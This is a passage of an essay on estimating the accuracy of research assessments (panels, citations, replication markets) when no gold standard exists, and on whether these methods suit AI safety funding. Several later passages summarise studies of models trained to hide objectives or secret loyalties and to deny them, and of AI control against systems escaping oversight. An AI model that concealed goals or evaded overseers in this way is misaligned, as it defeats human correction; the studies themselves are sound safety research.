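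With an independent third measure, researchers can still answer the question that Traag and Waltman left open. Dividing r₁₃ by r₂₃ gives l₁ ÷ l₂, even if measures 1 and 2 share errors, as long as neither shares any with measure 3. If replication results correlated with panel grades at 0.30 and with citations at 0.15, the panel's correlation with true value would be twice that of citations. The two values could be 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 0.2. To tell which, researchers would need to know how accurate the replications are. But the third measure need not be very accurate to show which of the other two is better, as long as it shares no errors with them and the sample is large enough.

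### Estimating errors without a gold standard

Medicine has a yes-or-no version of the problem, in which a patient either has a disease or doesn't and every available test is sometimes wrong. Walter and Irwig warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

Treating a panel's judgments as correct can make a program look either worse or better than it is. Suppose that the panel and the program each classify 80 per cent of articles correctly as excellent or not. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of articles, so the program appears to be wrong 32 per cent of the time instead of 20. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the program appears to make none.

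Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who is ill. They give both tests to everyone in two populations that differ in how common the disease is. In each population, they record the shares of people who test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, and neither. These four shares add up to 1, so each population provides three independent numbers, six in total. There are also six unknowns: each test's false-positive and false-negative rates, and the prevalence in each population.

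They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated prevalences of 2.7 and 71.7 per cent, and miss rates of 3.4 and 3.1 per cent for the two tests. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent. The close match is encouraging, but they could check their estimates only because a better test, bacterial culture, was available.

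The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. It also assumes conditional independence, which means that among people with the disease, and among people without it, one test's mistakes don't make the other's more likely. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Finally, the method assumes that the tests are better than chance, which rules out a second solution that fits equally well but swaps the labels "ill" and "healthy".

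For research assessment, the populations might be two fields with different shares of excellent work. Equal error rates would require panels to be equally strict in both fields, which the Australian results make doubtful. Conditional independence is even harder to defend. If the articles rated highly by the panel and the highly cited articles were both exactly those in famous journals, the two measures would never disagree, and the model's estimate of both error rates would be zero.

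Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate each rater's error rates from several raters' classifications of the same cases. The procedure starts with a guess about each case's true category, such as the majority's view. It estimates each rater's errors against these guesses, improves the guesses by giving accurate raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies Dawid and Skene's model to anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists assessing teeth.

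The model is useful when raters differ in skill and make their mistakes independently, but it fails when they share a prejudice. Suppose five reviewers judge 100 papers, 50 of which are excellent. Four reviewers reject the same 20 excellent papers because the topic is unfamiliar but judge the rest correctly, while the fifth judges every paper correctly. The model will classify only 30 papers as excellent and rate the four reviewers as perfect. It will estimate the fifth reviewer's false-positive rate at 29 per cent, because that reviewer praised 20 of the 70 papers it classified as not excellent.

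Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out how these models turn the associations between tests into estimates of accuracy. They found that the estimates are reasonable under conditional independence but have no basis without it, and cautioned against using the models in practice. Their caution seems right for panels and citations, whose errors have several plausible common causes, though it may be too strict for tests with clearly unrelated mechanisms.

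### What disagreement can reveal

If each paper has one correct decision, then whenever two committees disagree about a paper, at least one of them is wrong. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 disagreed on 23.0 per cent of papers, so their error rates must average at least 11.5 per cent. Their agreement on the other papers sets no upper limit on that average, since both may have been wrong.

Correlations give a similar bound. HEFCE found a correlation of 0.38 between citation counts and panel grades. If the two were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated or shared, neither could correlate with quality at more than about √0.38 = 0.62. If their errors could offset each other, the limit would rise to √((1 + 0.38) ÷ 2) = 0.83. This could happen if panels mainly judged rigour, citations mainly reflected usefulness, and quality meant both.

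Disagreements that follow a pattern also show where to look for errors. In Dix's comparison of computing areas, either the panel's ratings or the citation metrics must have been too high or too low for some areas.

Experiments can uncover an error that two measures share. When Huber and colleagues changed the author's name on a manuscript, its unknown true value stayed the same, so the change in verdict had to be error. Cronbach and Meehl describe a related test for exams. If coaching raises pupils' scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the exam measures something other than ability. Researchers could test grades in the same way by rewriting an abstract without changing the research. These tests detect only the errors that someone thinks to look for.

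### Value that appears later and value that never appears

Some kinds of value can't be observed at first but can be later. A finding may replicate, a drug may turn out to work, and a proof may survive twenty years of scrutiny. Cronbach and Meehl call a test's correlation with a criterion measured later its predictive validity. Once the criterion has been measured, an assessor can check old grades against it and learn how far to trust new ones, if the judges and the kind of work haven't changed much.

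Waiting to see how the research turns out also has problems. A department with high grades receives more money and may do better work because of it, which makes the grades look more accurate than they were. Projects that a funder rejected may never take place, so nobody learns how good they would have been.

Averted harms are different because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a study persuades an airline to replace a type of bolt, and none of its planes crash. The study's value is the difference between that outcome and what would have happened with the old bolts. If many airlines faced the same decision and some kept the old bolts, comparing crash rates could show the average benefit, but not which planes the study had saved.

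Even the average is unavailable for a catastrophe that could happen only once, such as those that some AI safety research aims to prevent. Years without a disaster could mean that prevention had worked or that there was never any danger. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, for example by checking in a laboratory whether the old bolts crack, but they can never correlate anyone's grades with the research's true value.

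### Whether there is a true value to find

All of this assumes that articles have a true value which panels try to estimate. One objection is that research quality partly consists of expert judgement. A discipline's members decide which questions matter and what counts as a contribution, so on this view a panel's considered verdict helps to make an article excellent, much as a court's verdict makes someone legally guilty. Asking whether the panel was right would then make little sense.

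Campbell and Fiske quote the physicist Percy Bridgman, who took a similar view of measurement in general. He held that, strictly speaking, different sets of measuring operations define different concepts. By that standard, panel grades and citation scores measure different things, so neither is a flawed version of the other.

The objection is strongest for significance within a discipline, which depends on what its members find worth pursuing. It is weaker for rigour, since a mistaken proof is mistaken even if every panel member accepts it. Disagreement between panels is also a problem for the objection, and different REF sub-panels often disagreed about the same article. Someone could reply that such an article is excellent for one discipline and merely good for another, but the NeurIPS committees also disagreed, and they served the same field. Another reply is that quality depends on what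 well-informed experts would conclude if they had enough time. In that case, real panels only estimate what those experts would conclude, and their estimates can share errors.

The objection fails for aims outside the academy. Cronbach and Meehl discuss psychiatrists who rate patients for "compulsive rigidity", and point out that the term is supposed to describe the patient, not "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". Similarly, a charity that funds malaria research wants fewer people to die of malaria. A panel of experts may be its best guide to which projects will achieve this, but the number of deaths doesn't depend on what the panel thinks of the research.

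## Does the evidence carry over to AI safety research?

A charity that funds AI safety research wants to lower the risk of serious harm, but no panel or citation database records how much a paper has lowered it. It is tempting to reason from what assessors can record:

1. Citations track expert ratings, at least in averages over many papers.
2. Expert ratings track the quality of research.
3. The better a piece of safety research is, the more it reduces risk.

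If all of this holds, well-cited or highly rated safety work should reduce risk the most.

Even fairly strong links make a weak chain. Suppose each of the three correlations is 0.7. If every link adds only its own independent error, citations correlate with risk reduction at

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34.

The result can also be worse, because correlations don't have to carry over from one link to the next. If ratings correlate with quality at a, and quality correlates with risk reduction at b, the correlation between ratings and risk reduction can be as low as

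ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For a = b = 0.7 this is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. Ratings could then be uncorrelated with risk reduction, even though both links are strong. This might happen if reviewers favoured popular topics, where one more project changes little because many people already work on them.

### Citations in a small and scattered field

Citations agreed best with the REF panels in Physics, Clinical Medicine and Public Health. These are large subjects with established journals that the citation databases cover well. Safety researchers publish in journals, at machine learning conferences and workshops, and as preprints, company reports and forum posts. *An alignment journal features and policies*, the plan for a new journal, *Alignment*, says that none of these is the main venue for alignment research, the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.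 HEFCE's comparison would have missed much of this work, because forum posts and company reports seldom have a DOI.

The British subject closest to AI safety is computing, where the correlation was 0.48 for single papers and only 0.49 for departments. Within computing, Dix found that artificial intelligence received about as many 4* grades as its citations predicted, which is more encouraging. But those outputs were published by 2013, when very little AI research was about safety.

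Safety groups are also small. In the model of averaging, citations and ratings correlate at 0.63 for groups with 10 papers and 0.88 for groups with 50. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a funder who chose the better-cited of two 10-paper groups would also pick the higher-rated one about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for 50-paper groups. The agreement would be weaker if safety groups differed less in average quality than the model's departments do, or if their papers were too new to have collected many citations. In HEFCE's newest papers the correlation was only 0.15.

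### Who the peers are

A panel's average rating improves with more reviewers only if their errors differ, and AI safety has few independent reviewers to choose from. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, the managing editors of *Alignment*, introduce four advisers who all work or have worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The editors also expect the journal's philanthropic funders to influence how it develops. The advisers are well qualified, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. But if reviewers from the same companies share a view of how AI could become dangerous, five of them provide less information than five reviewers with different backgrounds.

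Funding creates similar overlaps. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the background of AI control, a set of methods meant to keep an AI system safe even if it tries to escape its overseers. The non-profit Redwood Research developed the approach with money from Open Philanthropy and two other philanthropic funders. Google DeepMind and staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, have endorsed it. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is also an expert adviser to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the AI Security Institute runs. AI control may well deserve this support, but counting the developers, the funders and the AI Security Institute as separate votes in its favour would overstate the evidence.

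Despite these ties, safety experts disagree about which research agendas are worth pursuing. In the survey, seven experts rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. They used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce severe harm) to 5 (strongly agree). The mean was 3.43 and the variance 2.95. Only two sets of seven ratings fit these figures:

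5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1.

In either case, nobody was neutral. Two experts could agree that a circuit analysis paper was careful and original but disagree completely about whether the approach was worth funding. If they had to give the paper a single score, a reader could not tell whether they had judged the paper or the approach.

### Good research and lower risk

REF panels grade originality, significance and rigour, but a paper's effect on risk also depends on whether anyone uses the result and what would have happened without it. If another team would have published the same finding six months later, the funder has only made it available six months sooner, however good the paper is. A paper can even increase risk, whereas the lowest quality grade only means that the work is worthless. Research on predicting which capabilities will emerge in larger models ranked first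 in the survey, but one respondent worried that it could also help advance dangerous capabilities.

Excellent research can have an uncertain effect on risk, as circuit analysis shows. Suppose a team identifies exactly which parts of a small model do arithmetic, and other teams replicate the result. The paper is original and rigorous, but it lowers risk only if someone can extend the method to a large model, use it to find a dangerous tendency, and persuade the developer to act. The seven experts' ratings suggest that people who know the area disagree about whether this will happen.

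Access control, at the other extreme, covers ordinary security work, such as restricting who can reach a model and through which interfaces. Experts rated its importance at 4.75 on average, and only two of the 76 ranked areas scored higher. A panel looking for originality would probably give low marks to a project that applied established security practice to an AI company's servers, even though the project might stop a theft. Only four experts rated this area, however, and they doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much, rating its tractability at 2.75.

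In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a grantmaker makes a similar case for unglamorous work. He credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who have worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, on things like export controls, companies' safety policies and some technical research. This is one funder's impression, but if he is right, much of the valuable work doesn't produce papers to cite or grade.

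Even rigorous experiments may address the wrong question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, so researchers have to study proxies. *Are we full of bullshit?*, a post by a member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong, says that machine learning experiments are fairly easy to replicate, but that it is unclear how much they show about whether and how AI might kill everyone, the question that motivates them. A reviewer can check whether an experiment supports its stated conclusion, but it is much harder to judge whether that conclusion applies to future systems.

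A funder could skip quality and estimate the effect on risk directly. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tries this for GovAI, a research group on AI governance. He assumes a 12 per cent chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30 per cent chance that this happens in Britain, and a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind is then the builder. He guesses that GovAI's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 per cent. The reduction in risk is then

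0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.16 per cent.

Sempere's own total is half of this, because he also multiplies by the initial 50 per cent. He admits that the five points are a crude guess and that a better estimate might be anywhere from under half a point to more than five. The answer could therefore change tenfold, and grading GovAI's papers more accurately would do little to narrow that range.

### How people judge safety work now

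Much technical safety research is reviewed at machine learning conferences. At one of these, NeurIPS, the two committees of 2021 agreed at a kappa of 0.34. The plan for *Alignment* says that conference reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated, and that they value short-term gains in capability over understanding. It also says that workshops are poor filters and that forums give deep expert scrutiny only to the most popular work. These criticisms come from people setting up a competitor, and the plan gives no measurements to support them.

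The journal *Alignment* intends to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. In a trial at the ODYSSEY conference, reviewing cost about $850 per paper. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, the journal has begun inviting selected papers and plans to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its editors will ask whether a paper is theoretically sound and deepens understanding, but they do not want to place too much confidence in anyone's ability to assess its long-term impact. This is a sensible limit for a journal, but it means acceptance will be evidence that a paper is good rather than that it reduces risk.

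Funders have to judge impact. In one call for proposals, the AI Security Institute asks applicants to show a clear path to impact and to propose research that would not otherwise take place. In a separate round, it received over 300 applications for work on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. More than 150 external reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, and an expert panel then chose 20. According to the institute, the Alignment Project also selects in two stages, first checking short expressions of interest against fixed criteria and then inviting full applications.

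None of these announcements reports how far the reviewers agreed, but the Norwegian grant data give some idea of what to expect. Suppose two panels each fund 20 of the same 300 applications, and their average scores correlate at 0.5, the lower end of the Norwegian range. If the scores are normally distributed, the panels would have only five or six grants in common, about 27 per cent of each panel's choices.

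O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate whole areas of research instead of papers or proposals. They invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors on leading papers in each of 105 areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated each area's importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues then ranked the areas by the product of the two average ratings. This ranking is closer to what a funder needs than a quality grade is, because the importance question is about severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

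The ranking is fragile. The first-place area's average importance of 5.00 came from only three people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an average of three has a standard error of 0.58. The top 15 areas all scored between 4 and 5 on importance, so an error of that size could change their order. Many respondents probably rated the areas they worked in, and O'Brien and colleagues can't check whether this biased the results because the survey was anonymous.

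On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, members judge posts again about a year later. They first nominate posts, then spend a month writing reviews, and finally vote. Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, one of strength 4 uses 10, and one of strength 9 uses 45. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* reports that members nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024. Of these, 196 received at least one review and a positive total, and 50 were to appear in a "best of" list. Only 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted, and the forum gave more weight to the votes of members with greater voting power.

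The delay lets readers say whether a post still seems right and whether it changed what they did. The forum also displays popular critical reviews alongside winning posts, as it did for a leading post on AI control. But the voters come from the community that made the posts popular, and the review covers every topic on the forum, not just AI. Voters also can't tell after a year whether a post reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

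### How far the judges agree

Sempere's experiment is the most direct evidence on whether people agree about the value of safety grants. He asked six people whose judgement he trusted to compare nine grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. They estimated how much more valuable one grant was than another, taking into account whether the work could have found money elsewhere. Most used two methods, comparing pairs of grants and then sorting the grants into a hierarchy, and gave 90 per cent confidence intervals. In many cases, a person's two intervals for the same grant did not overlap. People who were that inconsistent with themselves are unlikely to have agreed closely with one another.

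After an hour's discussion, the estimates mostly agreed. Sempere tests this by checking whether the intervals overlap, which is a lenient standard. For one grant, the narrowest of the six intervals ran from 48 to 90 in arbitrary units of value, and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000. All six include the values from 48 to 54, but the widest would overlap with almost anything. As with the mock NIH panels, agreement within one group after a discussion doesn't mean that another group would agree with it. Sempere regards the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy and suggests that a separate group repeat the exercise.

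Raters agree more when they have a narrow checklist. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) scores eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on eight observable research practices. A second coder scored three of the papers and gave the same score in 20 of 24 cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. That is far above the figures for journal and grant reviewers, but it is based on only three papers and gives three-quarters credit for scores one point apart. According to the paper, following good practices may not amount to research quality or an effect on safety. Agreement may have been high because it is easier to check for observable practices than to judge quality.

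Evidence from related areas doesn't settle much either. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* compares readers' votes with estimates of impact for eight posts on a forum about effective altruism, not AI safety specifically. The correlation is 0.4, but with only eight posts the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 machine-written research proposals, also not about safety, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best language models correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, which the paper describes as comparable to the agreement between the experts. But a third expert as reliable as the first two would have correlated with that average at about 0.63, so the models did slightly worse than another expert would have.

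None of these studies compares experts' ratings of AI safety research with citations, so they can't show whether the two agree even as well as they do in computing.

### Rejecting bad work

Experts who don't know which projects will reduce risk can still often see that a proof has a gap, that an experiment lacks a control, or that a team has no way of getting the data it needs. The earlier evidence from grant review suggests that reviewers agree more about weak work than about the best. Sempere's participants also broadly agreed that some of the grants were close to worthless. Nobody checked whether they were right, but a funder could act on this kind of agreement more easily than on a precise ranking.

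Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals. Half have a fatal flaw, and 10 of the sound ones would reduce risk, but the reviewers cannot tell which 10. They reject 40 of the flawed proposals and, by mistake, 5 of the sound ones, including one of the 10. Just by finding flaws, they have considerably improved the funder's chance of picking a proposal that would reduce risk. That chance was 10 per cent in a random draw from all 100 proposals, and it is 9 ÷ 55, or about 16 per cent, in a random draw from the remaining 55.

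Errors also matter more in safety research than in many other fields, because a mistaken demonstration that an AI system is safe could lead a company to release it. Quality and risk are therefore most closely connected for the weakest work, which panels also judge most reliably.

A filter can still reject good research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* scored two influential papers on red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour in a model), and both got 0 on five of the eight practices. A funder who required these practices might have rejected both. Reviewers may also mistake an unfamiliar approach for a flawed one, and another panel might make the same mistake because reviewers share so many assumptions.

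Errors may become harder to find as AI systems do more of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that mistakes in automated work are likely to be harder to spot than human ones, even if the systems are not trying to deceive anyone. It also warns that a safety assessment could rest on a very large number of AI-produced results whose errors are correlated in ways that are hard to notice. A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time could approve every one and miss a false assumption they all share.

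## What can be checked before outcomes are known

Evaluators can already test some of the steps between a safety project and lower risk, although nobody can compare a paper with the harm it prevented. They can check whether a method finds a problem someone created deliberately, whether another team gets the same result when it repeats the study, whether AI developers use the work, and whether the work still looks good years later.

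### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test a method for finding hidden problems by planting a problem and checking whether the method finds it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then had four teams investigate the model without being told what the objective was. Three teams found it. But one model and four teams are too few to compare methods.

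Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it. A language model acting as investigator questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with an ordinary chat interface. The best additional tool, which has the model continue many varied texts, raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. A tool meant to push the model's internal state towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent.

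These success rates come from a comparison with a known truth, unlike a panel's grade. They also showed that some tools produced good evidence on their own but didn't help the investigator, which reviewers could easily have missed.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. On models trained on example conversations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared when the models also had the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these, if either, resembles a problem that arises by accident. The test doesn't measure false alarms, because every model had something to find and wrong guesses were not penalised.

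Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested fixes for known problems instead. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and revised them for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

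(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

If a perfect score is 1, a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.5 because it closes half the gap. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

They also paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to develop 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent. The best automated methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

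Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep revising theirs. The automated score is also the best of about 150, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. Researchers at the leading AI companies might also have done better than these 28.

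A test like this works only for failures that someone has already described and measured. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they acknowledge that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

### Expert judgement of machine-made research

Many research questions have no benchmark. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after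 small tests and presented weak negative results as findings.

The graders had spent months on the same questions, so they knew them better than a typical conference reviewer would. But they also knew that a machine had written the papers, had their own preferred approaches, and were coauthors of the study. Some faults, such as exceeding the page limit, were easy to verify, and the rejections were probably right. Still, two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents succeed.

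The study also can't show how well the graders distinguish good work from bad, since they graded only bad papers. The same goes for the agents' automated reviewer, which rejected every draft and may reject everything. A test that mixed machine-made and human papers on the same question and hid who wrote them would be more informative.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median estimate of the chance that a paper would get at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical obstacles wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Recording such predictions takes little effort and lets a funder find out later whose judgement was good.

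### Replication and forecasts of it

Replication, testing the same question with new data, can expose a fluke. It is slow and expensive, so researchers have asked whether experts can predict the outcome. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined forecasts for 103 findings from four replication projects. Participants gave probabilities in a survey, then traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. A final price of at least 0.50 counted as a prediction that the finding would replicate. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

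| Findings | Number | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Simple guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, three journals | 40 | 15 | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, multi-laboratory project | 24 | 11 | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 50 | 73% | 66% | 51% |

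The forecasters were too optimistic. The average market price implied that 63 per cent of the findings would replicate, but only 49 per cent did. Their predictions of failure were right more often than their predictions of success, as is true of reviewers in other settings. Of the 31 findings that the markets expected to fail, 28 did, but so did 25 of the other 72.

Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less (fairly strong statistical evidence) replicated 74 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. A simple rule predicting that only the first group would replicate would have been correct for about 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets. The market prices did contain more information than this rule, since they correlated with the outcomes at 0.58, against 0.46 for the two p-value groups.

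Newer results are similar. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a programme in which 49 per cent of 164 social science papers replicated. Two ways of collecting human forecasts predicted replication correctly at most 76 and 78 per cent of the time, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. Whether a result replicated was only weakly related to other signs of credibility, such as whether it held up under a different analysis of the same data. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) found that even an original study and a replication together often contain too little information for a definite conclusion.

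Experts did much worse when they had to predict which of two AI methods would work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), groups of five experts voted on 45 pairs of ideas, on topics that included alignment. The majority was right 48.9 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority in 75.1 per cent of cases, compared with the 69 per cent expected if all five had tossed coins. The pairs came from a deliberately difficult part of the data, and with only 45 pairs the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Even so, this task is closer to a funder's than forecasting replications is, because a proposal has no results, and therefore no p-value, to base a judgment on.

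These studies measure whether a result recurs or a method scores better, and neither has to lower risk.

### Use by developers and later ratings

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, and may also write safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If developers name a method in one of these documents and explain which decision it changed, that is good evidence that the research affected practice, and much stronger evidence than a bare citation.

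The documents are incomplete, however. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. The example concerns AI development rather than a safety method, but it shows that a developer may use a method without mentioning it in a system card.

A method can succeed in a trial without being adopted. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit. The released version went through Anthropic's full alignment training instead and scored 72 per cent.

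Developers may also adopt a method because it is cheap or makes a product more useful, and another team might have developed something similar anyway. Research that persuades a company not to build a system may never appear in a system card.

Rating work again years later lets judges use information the first raters lacked, such as which ideas others could build on. Some computer science conferences do this informally by giving test-of-time awards to papers from about ten years earlier. But only a few papers win and the rest get no grades, so the awards can't show how many good papers the original reviewers underrated.

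A funder could instead re-rate a random sample of its old projects, including the obscure ones, and compare the new scores with the originals. If both sets have a reliability of 0.6, noise alone would limit their correlation to about 0.6, so a correlation of 0.4 would be closer to the maximum than it looks. The new raters will know which projects became famous, so their scores may partly reflect reputation. They also won't know whether a project prevented a catastrophe.

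### A design for 40 projects

Suppose a funder has 40 projects, each with a report on its first results, and wants to decide which to extend. Four raters score each report from 1 to 5 for rigour and, separately, for its likely effect on risk. Two of the raters think that understanding models' internal workings is the most promising approach, and the other two think AI control is. All four submit their scores before any discussion. In each pair, one rater sees the names of the authors and institutions and the other doesn't. A second panel of four also scores ten of the projects, chosen at random.

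This takes 40 × 4 + 10 × 4 = 200 reviews. At $500 each, the low end of what the journal *Alignment* plans to pay per paper, the reviews would cost $100,000. Four raters per project is a compromise, given how unreliable single reviewers are.

Having raters from rival schools score rigour and effect on risk separately helps to locate a disagreement like the one over circuit analysis. If both schools give such a project 4 for rigour, but one gives it 4.5 for its effect on risk and the other 1.5, the overall average of 3.5 would look like mild approval and hide the split. The separate scores show the split, but not which school is right. If each rater's two scores are nearly always the same, the raters are probably giving one general impression twice.

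The funder can use the blind ratings to detect favouritism towards well-known authors. For each project, it subtracts the average blind score from the average score given with names shown, then compares this difference between 20 projects from well-known groups and 20 from others. If each single score has a random error of 1 point, the comparison has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The funder would probably detect a 1-point bonus for well-known groups but miss a 0.3-point one. Because the field is small, some blind raters will recognise the work, so the funder should ask blind raters to guess who wrote it.

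The ten duplicated projects measure the noise in the scores. If d is the difference between the two panels' averages for a project, the estimated error variance of one panel's average is

Σd² ÷ (2 × 10).

If the squared differences add up to 5, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The error in the difference between two projects' scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.7, so a gap of 0.3 is no reason to extend one project rather than the other. This estimate is rough because it uses only ten duplicates, and the true standard deviation for one panel could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.9.

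Raters also give probabilities for events that the funder can check within three years, such as another team reproducing the main result, the method working on a much larger model, or a developer reporting its use. Each forecast gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, the results show which raters are overconfident and whether one school predicts better than the other.

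If the funder can pay for only 15 replications, it should choose the projects at random. Replicating only the most promising ones would not show which projects the raters had wrongly dismissed. If the raters' forecasts were as accurate as the replication markets, an estimate of their accuracy from 15 outcomes would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. The outcomes could also serve as the third measure in the three-indicator method if their errors are unrelated to those of the ratings.

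Finally, the funder publishes each school's scores and reasons, leaving out the raters' names if naming them would make them less candid. Outsiders can then spot mistakes that both schools missed, and the funder can't present a split decision as a consensus. Parts of such a system already exist. *A framework for assessing the trustworthiness of scientific research findings* describes a platform that evaluates predictions made before results are known and a service that pays reviewers for finding errors in published articles.

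None of these checks can detect a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose both schools assume that dangerous future systems will work much like today's language models, and this assumption turns out to be wrong. The blind scores could match the other scores, the duplicate panels could agree, and replications on today's models could succeed as predicted, even though the projects would do nothing to make the future systems safer.
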